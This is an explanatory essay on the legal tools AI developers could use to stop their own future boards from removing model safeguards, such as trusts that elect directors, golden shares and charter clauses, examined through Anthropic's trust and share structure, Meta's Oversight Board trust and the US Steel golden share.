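# How AI developers can legally bind themselves against removing safeguards

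## How a company can bind its own future decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models train them to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous answers, and limit who may use the models and for what. A company can ordinarily remove these safeguards after putting them in place. To make removal harder, it can use the law to give someone outside the company a say in the decision. The available legal instruments are mostly old ones, such as trusts, special classes of shares, restrictions on property, and contracts that require payment for a breach. They vary considerably in how well they withstand attempts to undo them.

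Such an arrangement is a Ulysses contract, in which someone restricts their own later choices because they expect to be tempted to choose badly. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), showed that restricting one's own choices can also influence other people. A negotiator who visibly cannot give way may get better terms than one who can. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), used Homer's story as an example of a general practice, acting now to make a particular choice more likely later. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he was warier of extending the idea from individuals to whole societies, because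 the people who write a constitution are often binding others, who never agreed to it.

That worry also applies to companies. Odysseus himself ordered the ropes that held him, but a company's directors retire, its owners sell and its managers move on, so the people who want to be free of a promise may never have made it. They may also have better reasons for dropping it than their predecessors had for making it. Odysseus's sailors could not hear him countermand his order, whereas a company's employees take orders from the current board. A company can also loosen its own rules by amending them.

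### A developer whose models will not help with a coup

Suppose that Larch, an invented company incorporated in Delaware, trains models that refuse to plan a coup, draft a decree that cancels an election, or otherwise help anyone seize power illegally. Larch's founders want the models to keep refusing, even when Larch's own people ask. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends something similar for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets out its rules on catastrophic risk, proposes controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around a developer's internal usage rules.

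Some years later, Larch has a different board that wants to remove the refusal. Perhaps a rival sells a model without one, a government customer finds it a nuisance, or a director has political ambitions. Commercial pressure alone could persuade the board. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as they face Chinese models that will answer almost anything.

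The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the general process "amoral drift", and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains how it works. A bidder offers to buy a public company at a high price, planning to raise profits by dropping a costly ethical practice. Each small stockholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and drop the practice themselves to keep control, and all of this can happen without anyone acting maliciously.

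The later board might also be right to want a safeguard changed. A rule that the model must refuse to help with coups, if drafted too broadly, could block help for a historian who studies them or an agency preparing to stop one. Any legal instrument that stops a bad board from weakening the rule will also stop a sensible board from correcting it, unless its terms distinguish between the two kinds of change.

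### The company law involved

A board of directors runs a Delaware corporation. Stockholders own its shares, elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as a merger. The corporation's highest internal document is its charter, or certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state. To change the charter, the board ordinarily proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings and officers. Stockholders can amend them, and so can the board if the charter allows it. A contract binds the company to an outside party, but a company that breaks one usually owes only money. Board resolutions and published policies rank lowest.

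How firmly a policy, charter clause or contract binds a company depends on whose agreement the company needs to undo it. The board alone can undo a policy. A charter clause can be undone only if the board and the stockholders both agree, so it binds the company more firmly, although a single buyer can end up controlling both. Only a contract requires an outsider's agreement by default, and the company can often pay to get out of it.

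Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. These duties can conflict with a safeguard. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation.

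In a Delaware public benefit corporation, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form. It lets directors turn down money for the sake of the mission but does little to make them do so. Delaware courts review the balancing under the business judgment rule, which means judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without conflicts of interest. The outsiders whom the form is supposed to help have no right to sue over the balancing, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes, and stockholders have only a weak right to do so.

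If Larch were a public benefit corporation, its founders could keep the refusal at some cost to profit, but a later board could weigh the same interests and drop it. The board and holders of an ordinary majority of the stock could also amend the charter so that Larch was no longer a public benefit corporation. The legal form would therefore permit Larch to keep the refusal but not require it to, as a Ulysses contract would.

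### The parts of a restriction

Any instrument that does bind has four parts, and a gap in one of them can undo the other three.

1. The act restricted. This is harder to write than it looks. "Removing the refusal" could mean retraining the present model, releasing a successor that never had the refusal, or keeping a private copy without it for the chief executive. Yet a ban on every such copy would go too far. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company tests for dangerous capabilities on models without their safety training, because a model that refuses may hide what it is able to do. Larch's clause would have to let testing through and still catch the chief executive.
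2. The holder, meaning the outside person or body that must consent before the company removes the safeguard.
3. The enforcer, meaning whoever has the legal right to go to court if the company goes ahead anyway. The holder and the enforcer may be different people. A holder who cannot sue, and has nobody to sue on their behalf, can refuse consent and then watch the company ignore the refusal.
4. The way out, meaning the conditions on which the restriction can lawfully change or end. With no way out at all, the founders' drafting mistakes become permanent. With an easy one, the restriction binds nobody.

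### Why a published policy does not bind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best recent example of a promise with some of these parts missing. Under the policy, if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to have a matching set of protections in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

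In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training matched the capabilities of one that already needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic said "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". As a last resort, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

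Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic set out recommendations that the whole industry would have to follow to keep catastrophic risk low, but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, regardless of what its rivals do. But it now promised to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, and this promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with models that capable has strong protections, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own are as good.

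*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, attributes it to ambiguous capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. The company's underlying argument was that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

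*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) describes a further problem that applies to self-binding in general. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that its models lacked the capabilities that would have triggered a pause. Anthropic was bound by the restriction and also judged whether it applied. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but an instrument that lets the bound party decide whether it has been triggered encourages such calls.

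Anthropic did not need outside permission for any of these changes. Under both versions of the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to choose directors. The board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent. No outsider could enforce the policy either, because Anthropic had made its promise to the public at large and given nobody a contractual right to it. Anthropic could also lower its requirements without amending the policy. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed this if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

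According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), that exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy. By July 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had published nine versions in under three years.

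Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many close observers saw this as a broken promise, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

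That last view goes too far. Karnofsky says the old policy made the models more resistant to misuse than they would otherwise have been, because a publicly declared goal got busy people in many departments to cooperate. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. So a published policy can change what a company does from day to day. But it cannot stop a board that has decided to change the policy, and Larch's founders need it only for that purpose. If they had merely published their refusal, the later board could end it by voting once and announcing the change in a blog post.

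### What a restriction has to survive

A stronger instrument can still fail, and Larch's founders should expect trouble in four situations. First, a determined board with good lawyers may try to escape the restriction without the holder's consent. It might look for a power of amendment, a subsidiary that the restriction does not reach, or a reading of "the model" that excludes next year's. Second, the holder may consent to a release because it is honestly persuaded, because it is paid, or because the company's friends have replaced the original trustees. There is no obvious legal way to shield the holder from these influences. Third, a buyer may take over Larch, or buy only the weights and leave the company and its promises behind. Fourth, Larch may become insolvent. Its creditors will then want the best price for the model, and bankruptcy law may let the company stop performing a contract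 and leave the other side with a claim for money.

There is disagreement over whether any of this is worth attempting. Hart and Zingales think founders can resist drift with devices that Delaware law already permits, such as protective charter provisions and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such devices have failed at AI companies and will keep failing because they restrain stockholders but not the employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Those were the groups that got OpenAI's dismissed chief executive reinstated in 2023. Karnofsky objects to rigid commitments in general because they are harder to get right than they look, and a wrong one can force a company into the less safe course. The legal scholar Emilie Aguirre, whose work the *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites, wants corporate law to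 include a voluntary mechanism designed for making such commitments. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers at once.

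## Giving an independent trust the power to choose the board

Founders who worry about a future board can try to change who elects it. Anthropic did this in 2023. It created a new class of stock with the power to elect what would eventually be a majority of the board, and gave all of that stock to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees kept that power when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026.

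### The case for electors with no money at stake

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers who stand to lose from a deal can ask for better terms, but the general public can't because it isn't a party to the deal. Anthropic reasoned that the larger the externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance will protect outsiders. It expected AI's externalities to be unprecedented, ranging from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", and thought that law and social norms had not yet caught up.

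Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but stockholders still choose the directors of such a company, and most stockholders want profit. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust that has the usual power over directors but gains nothing from a higher share price. A director chosen by the trust can vote to delay a dangerous model without expecting to lose the seat for it. Anthropic did not want the trustees involved in daily business. It created the trust for rare and extreme decisions, such as whether to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks or hurry to release it first.

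The lawyers who designed the arrangement had to commit Anthropic to safety and still leave it able to earn profits for its investors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led commercially.

With a trust of this kind, Larch's founders would also not have to define in advance what counts as removing the refusal to help with a coup. Trustees could judge whether a change the board proposed would correct an overbroad rule or abandon a good one, which is not possible with a fixed clause. But keeping the refusal in place would then depend on the trustees judging well.

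### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the English judge Sir William Grant held that a trust must have somebody in whose favor a court can enforce it. Charitable trusts are exempt because the attorney general can enforce them. A trust to keep an AI company responsible has no obvious beneficiary, and it would probably not count as a charity because its purpose includes the company's profits.

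Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code removes the difficulty by making a trust for a non-charitable purpose valid even if nobody in particular benefits, and by letting its founder name the people who may enforce it. A trust that holds personal property, which includes shares, also need not end on any fixed date, because Delaware no longer applies the common law rule that generally limited private purpose trusts to about a lifetime plus 21 years.

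Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust of this type. Its purpose matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines pursuing profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Five voting trustees make the decisions. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has a few narrow duties meant to keep the trust under Delaware law and in Delaware courts.

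The founders of a purpose trust have to choose its enforcers carefully, because nobody else has an obvious right to complain. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees are supposed to balance these enforcers' financial interests against the public's. The public would have no enforcer of its own if the trustees neglected safety, while a large investor could argue that trustees who pursued safety at great expense had strayed from the trust's purpose, which also includes profit.

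Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, feared that investors might use this power to take over the trust. He later reported, in a comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the trust's rules, but he had not verified this. Even if the claim is right, it addresses only the fear of a takeover, and the public would still have no one to enforce the trust on its behalf.

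### How the trustees get and use their power

The trust's only important asset is its Class T stock, which at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, so that Anthropic could correct mistakes in the design while the trustees' power was still small. Under the 2024 charter, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware, the trustees were due to gain the right to elect a third director on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

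The trustees were slow to use the power. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, with the trustees choosing four. Directors chosen by the trustees first held a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Kreps.

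The trustees' majority lasted only until Kreps resigned in May. The seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, described the board. The trustees had then chosen three directors and other stockholders had chosen three. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would ordinarily break a tie. So the trustees had the right to choose a majority, but because they had left one seat empty, the directors chosen by other stockholders could win a split vote.

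Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital often do. They appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in June 2026. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their approval. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether to keep them. The short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who does little or who has become inconvenient to the others.

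The arrangement therefore depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

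OpenAI has a related problem. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are at least supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

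The trustees also need to know what the company is doing. Anthropic's charter requires it to tell them in advance about certain major actions. Under the 2024 version, for example, it had to give them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. In that time they would have to meet, agree on a response and, if necessary, replace directors. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the duty to apply to transfers of as little as 2%. By 2026, according to loops, Anthropic also had to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Both requirements concern who controls the company or the model, so neither would alert trustees to a change in what the model refuses to do.

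A separate agreement gives the trustees a broad right to request other information and resources that they reasonably need. The company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort and expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. A trustee of Larch could use such a right to ask whether anyone had trained a copy of the model without the refusal, but would first have to suspect that someone had.

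### The structure since the listing

Anthropic changed its share structure when it went public. The table gives the terms from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with further details from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic kept the same structure in its first amendment to the filing a week later.

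| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own holdings | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes | No set end |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | An employee who joins a competitor loses it |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
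| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No | No expiry date |

The trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the founders have no vote in those elections. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, where the trustees have none, and they also control the election of the other three directors. Before the listing, outside investors who held preferred stock elected one of those three, so the listing increased the founders' power over the board but left the trustees' share of it unchanged.

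The founders can also give away most of their wealth without losing this control. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much stock they own. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote it, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

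### Who can change or end the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making important changes under the original design.

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been making agreements with their own appointees.
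3. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This is the stockholder override.

Anthropic called the override a "failsafe" in case the trustees went wrong, because it thought few people get a structure like this right on the first attempt. The majority required to use it would rise as the trustees' power grew, because by then the company would have more experience with the trust and the stakes would be higher.

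Until November 2025, holders of 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and non-voting preferred stock, could use the override. An automated check of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) found a second option, which required majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock. Together these could amount to much less than 75% of all votes, so the override was easier to use than the 75% figure suggests. Accounts from before the listing put the later threshold at 85%.

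Loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that would let other stockholders overrule the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. If so, stockholders could take away the trustees' power by changing the trust that owned the share, without changing the share itself.

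Anthropic published the trust agreement on October 26, 2026, as exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, together with an agreement among the founders. After a close reading of the statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The employees probably vote on this through their Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections".

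On this reading, there are now two ways to change or end the trust. The trustees can agree to it with the stockholders, whose general vote the founders control, or the founders and employees can act together against the trustees' wishes. Public investors cannot do it alone. The exact majorities depend on the wording of exhibit 99.1, so Mowshowitz's conclusion is better evidence of who can override the trustees than of how hard it is to do so.

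An 85% vote of stockholders would have required the agreement of many outside investors. If the votes of founders and employees are enough, the people who can release Anthropic from this Ulysses contract all work there or helped to found it. Employees may be more committed to safety than investors are, and a vote among thousands of them would be hard to keep secret. But their pay and prospects depend on the company, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

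If the Class T share ceased to exist while the founders' share remained, the trustees' seats would presumably go to the general vote, and the founders could elect the entire board. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that Anthropic told investors it had provided for such events to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. As with Larch, those provisions would allow the directors to keep a safeguard but would not require them to.

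The founders' share may well end first. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trustees would still choose the majority, and no founder bloc would control the other seats.

### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees can advise the board and replace its majority, but they do not approve changes to what Claude refuses and cannot veto the removal of a safeguard. Popular AI reports that Anthropic, in its registration statement, expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The Swiss magazine Bilanz, introducing a *Wall Street Journal* article in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), told readers that the trust can stop company decisions, which is true only indirectly.

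Suppose Larch had an identical trust and its board voted to remove the refusal. The trustees could dismiss four of the seven directors, elect four others and hope that the new board reversed the decision. They could not order it to do so, because Delaware directors, whoever elected them, owe the same duties to the company and all its stockholders. New directors would also need time to learn the business and give instructions, and meanwhile someone could use or copy the altered model. The threat of dismissal might deter the board from removing the refusal, but only if the directors believed that the trustees would find out and dismiss them.

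A trust that chooses the board could work well against a slow change in the company's priorities, since trustees who dislike the change can choose different directors year after year. It offers much less protection against one quick decision, and it doesn't help if the trustees themselves come to think the safeguard should be removed.

### The criticism that the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the trust in a 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had announced that stockholders could overrule the trustees but had not said what majorities this required, and outsiders did not know who held the votes. The trust agreement was secret and might contain other weaknesses. Anthropic also had not explained why the trustees took so long to elect a director or how they chose Kreps.

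Part of the answer was in the charter. To amend its provisions on the trust, Anthropic needed a large stockholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trustees had chosen three of the five, at least two of their choices would have had to agree. Stein-Perlman counted the absence of anything worse in the charter as a small point in the trust's favor. But he thought all his concerns still stood in some form, because stockholders' real power over the trust probably came from the agreement he could not see.

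In the 2026 filing, Anthropic answered the complaint about secrecy, at least for the trust agreement, and disclosed who controls the general vote. The trustees now also have a public voice of a sort, through a closing commentary in Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, which the company plans to publish every year. They have elected several directors, so the claim that they have no power at all is wrong.

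It is unclear whether the trustees would use that power against the company. In 2024, they went months without replacing two trustees who had left. In October 2026, they again had an empty trustee seat, as well as the board seat they had not filled. Stronger evidence comes from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its security was not ready. At least two directors whom the trustees had elected, Kreps and Hastings, were on the board at the time. The trustees' power over the board did not keep the promise in place, though they may have agreed that it was unwise.

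Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist who advises the government. They may be excellent judges of whether a board is honest and competent, but they would probably need to rely on others for the more technical question of whether a proposed change to a model's training would weaken a safeguard.

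### Meta's Oversight Board trust

Meta used the same kind of trust for a different purpose. Its Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's broader policy recommendations are not binding. In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust to hold and spend the Board's money, so that the Board would be more independent of the company that funds it. The trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), describes an irrevocable Delaware non-charitable trust, which means Meta cannot cancel it.

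The two trusts have nearly opposite strengths. Meta's trustees hold money but no special share in Meta, and they cannot elect or remove its directors. But the Oversight Board they fund can overrule Meta on a few narrow decisions, such as whether to remove a particular post. Anthropic's trustees have influence over all of the company's decisions, but they cannot overrule it on any of them, including whether to keep a particular safeguard.

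An irrevocable trust can still be changed. This one has been amended at least six times, most recently in December 2025. The papers for the 2023 amendment (Oversight Board, 2023) include a signature line for Meta to consent as the trust's creator. A right to consent lets Meta refuse changes it dislikes, so the company still has a say in the terms of its own oversight.

Money gives Meta more influence than the signature does. Facebook committed $130 million at the start, and Meta announced another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it gave irrevocably, but a body that will need more has a reason to avoid offending its only large donor. Anthropic's trustees can vote a share without a budget, so a funding cut could not take away their main power. They do depend on the company for information and for the resources to interpret it. Larch's founders could reduce that dependence by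 giving their trustees enough money at the outset to hire their own technical staff.

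## Giving an outsider a veto over named decisions

Larch's founders could give an outsider a veto over a few listed acts without changing how directors are chosen. The usual device is a golden share. It has little or no economic value, but the company needs its holder's consent before doing anything on the list. The holder has no say over hiring, prices or most products, but can block the removal of safeguards without first having to dismiss anyone.

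A list of acts is easier to define than good judgment, and easier to enforce in court. Courts usually defer to directors on how they balance competing interests. With a veto, a judge would mainly need to decide whether Larch did something on the list and whether the holder had agreed to it. The holder would also be freer than a director, because a stockholder who does not control the company can ordinarily vote as it likes. It could therefore refuse consent without showing that the refusal was good for business.

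Investors can also read the list and estimate what it will cost them, which is harder with a trust that might use its board majority for almost anything. The Yale law professor Macey (2025) points out that outsiders willingly invested in companies such as the investment bank Moelis after those companies disclosed contracts giving a controlling stockholder special powers. This is only modest evidence that outsiders would invest in Larch, because the founder who held those powers at Moelis also gained when the share price rose, and the holder of Larch's golden share would not.

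### Building the veto into a Delaware charter

Section 151(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company create a class of stock with whatever special rights its charter states. Larch's founders would create a class of one share, with no dividend and no vote on ordinary matters. Its terms would list the protected acts and forbid Larch from doing any of them without the holder's written consent. The terms would also bar the holder from selling the share and Larch from buying it back, and would name a successor in case the holder closed down.

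The veto belongs in the charter because section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Vice Chancellor Laster relied on that section in 2024 when he ruled against Moelis's contract with its founder, though he noted that the company could have done most of this through its charter. Lawyers still disagree about how much of a board's power a contract can give away.

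The founders then have to protect the list itself, or a later board and a majority of the stock could amend it. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives each class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change that class's powers, preferences or special rights. Larch's class has only one share, so such an amendment needs the consent of that share's holder.

Delaware courts read the class vote narrowly. In 2022 Fox amended its charter to protect its officers from paying damages for carelessness. Holders of its Class A shares, which ordinarily carry no vote, argued that the amendment required a class vote because it took away their ability to sue for those damages. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, in a ruling that also covered Snap, because that ability was not a special right of the Class A shares. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the trial court's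 reasoning means that the class vote protects only rights the charter expressly sets out.

Larch's lawyers should therefore put the list in the golden share's own terms. If one article of the charter said that Larch would keep the refusal, and a different article created the share, the company might be able to repeal the first without the holder's vote. The share's terms should also require the holder's consent to any change to them, so that nobody can argue about whether a change is adverse.

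Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code also lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does. Larch's charter could say that changing the golden share's terms requires the holder's consent and the votes of 80% of all the other shares. Section 242(b)(4) would then require the same 80% vote to remove that requirement. The 80% vote is useful mainly if the holder gives way, because a firm holder can already block a change alone. The drawback is that owners of just over a fifth of the stock could block a correction that the holder and everybody else wanted.

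Courts can read supermajority clauses narrowly too. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising company, required a two-thirds vote for amendments, and the company's chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. When it proposed to convert into a Nevada corporation, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that an ordinary majority was enough, because the clause did not cover conversions. Larch's lock would have to mention conversions and mergers by name.

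### The US Steel golden share

The best-known American golden share dates from June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a national security agreement that included an $11 billion investment and let the government choose a director and veto listed decisions. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from the company's charter, and the table below summarizes it.

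| Act that needs consent | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Amending the charter | Except as the security agreement allows |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporating abroad | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investments | Subject to receiving permits |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until June 18, 2027 for Granite City Works in Illinois and June 18, 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and events outside the company's control are exempt |
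| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Making a material purchase of a US business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Pricing steel, on average over six months, below 85% of a published index | None |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from certain state lenders and research money for Japan are exempt |
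| Cutting base salaries | Until June 18, 2030 |
| Materially changing how it sources raw materials and steel in the US | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers are exempt |

The Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) also lists moving production or jobs abroad. The charter's list does not include this item, which may come from the security agreement. Neither the government nor the companies have published that agreement in full.

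The charter names Donald J. Trump. It requires written consent from him or someone he designates while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording does not support that. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* notes that anything the company does without the required consent is void from the start.

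The veto seems to have moved within the charter. In the June 2025 version it was in a separate Article VI, and a lawyer who spoke to S&P Global that month saw the golden share as just "the hook to get the director". By November the company had restated its charter. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) describes himself as the holder of the company's Class G Preferred Stock and places his powers in Article IV(B), section 7. If those are the same consent rights, they are now part of the terms of a class of stock, which is where the Fox ruling suggests they are safest.

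The government threatened to use its veto within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people worked, but it reversed the decision after the administration objected. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, credits the *Wall Street Journal* with the first report. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics (2025), the White House said it had blocked the idling "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The threat was enough, so no court had to decide whether ending slab processing counted as idling a plant.

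In his November letter, Trump designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, to exercise the consent powers, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director.

The veto has also affected the United Steelworkers union, which has no right to use it. When the union negotiated a new contract in 2026, it already had some protection against jobs moving overseas, which it would normally have had to bargain for. But the veto did not cover moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears. The union partly closed this gap in its November deal, which commits US Steel to invest $4.5 billion in union-represented facilities, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). Labor specialists quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach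 of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) said the restrictions also made it harder for the company to change its investment plans and could make it more cautious about wages.

A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the arrangement as more flexible than the fixed rules in most such security agreements, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular act. Larch's founders would want that flexibility, since some changes to the refusal will be sensible. But the Granite City episode is weak evidence that a company would obey a private holder, because the president can hurt a steelmaker in many other ways, such as through tariffs, while a charity holding Larch's share could rely only on the share and the courts.

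Larch's founders should also avoid copying the choice of who holds the veto. The refusal is meant to stop people from seizing power illegally, and a head of government may be one of them.

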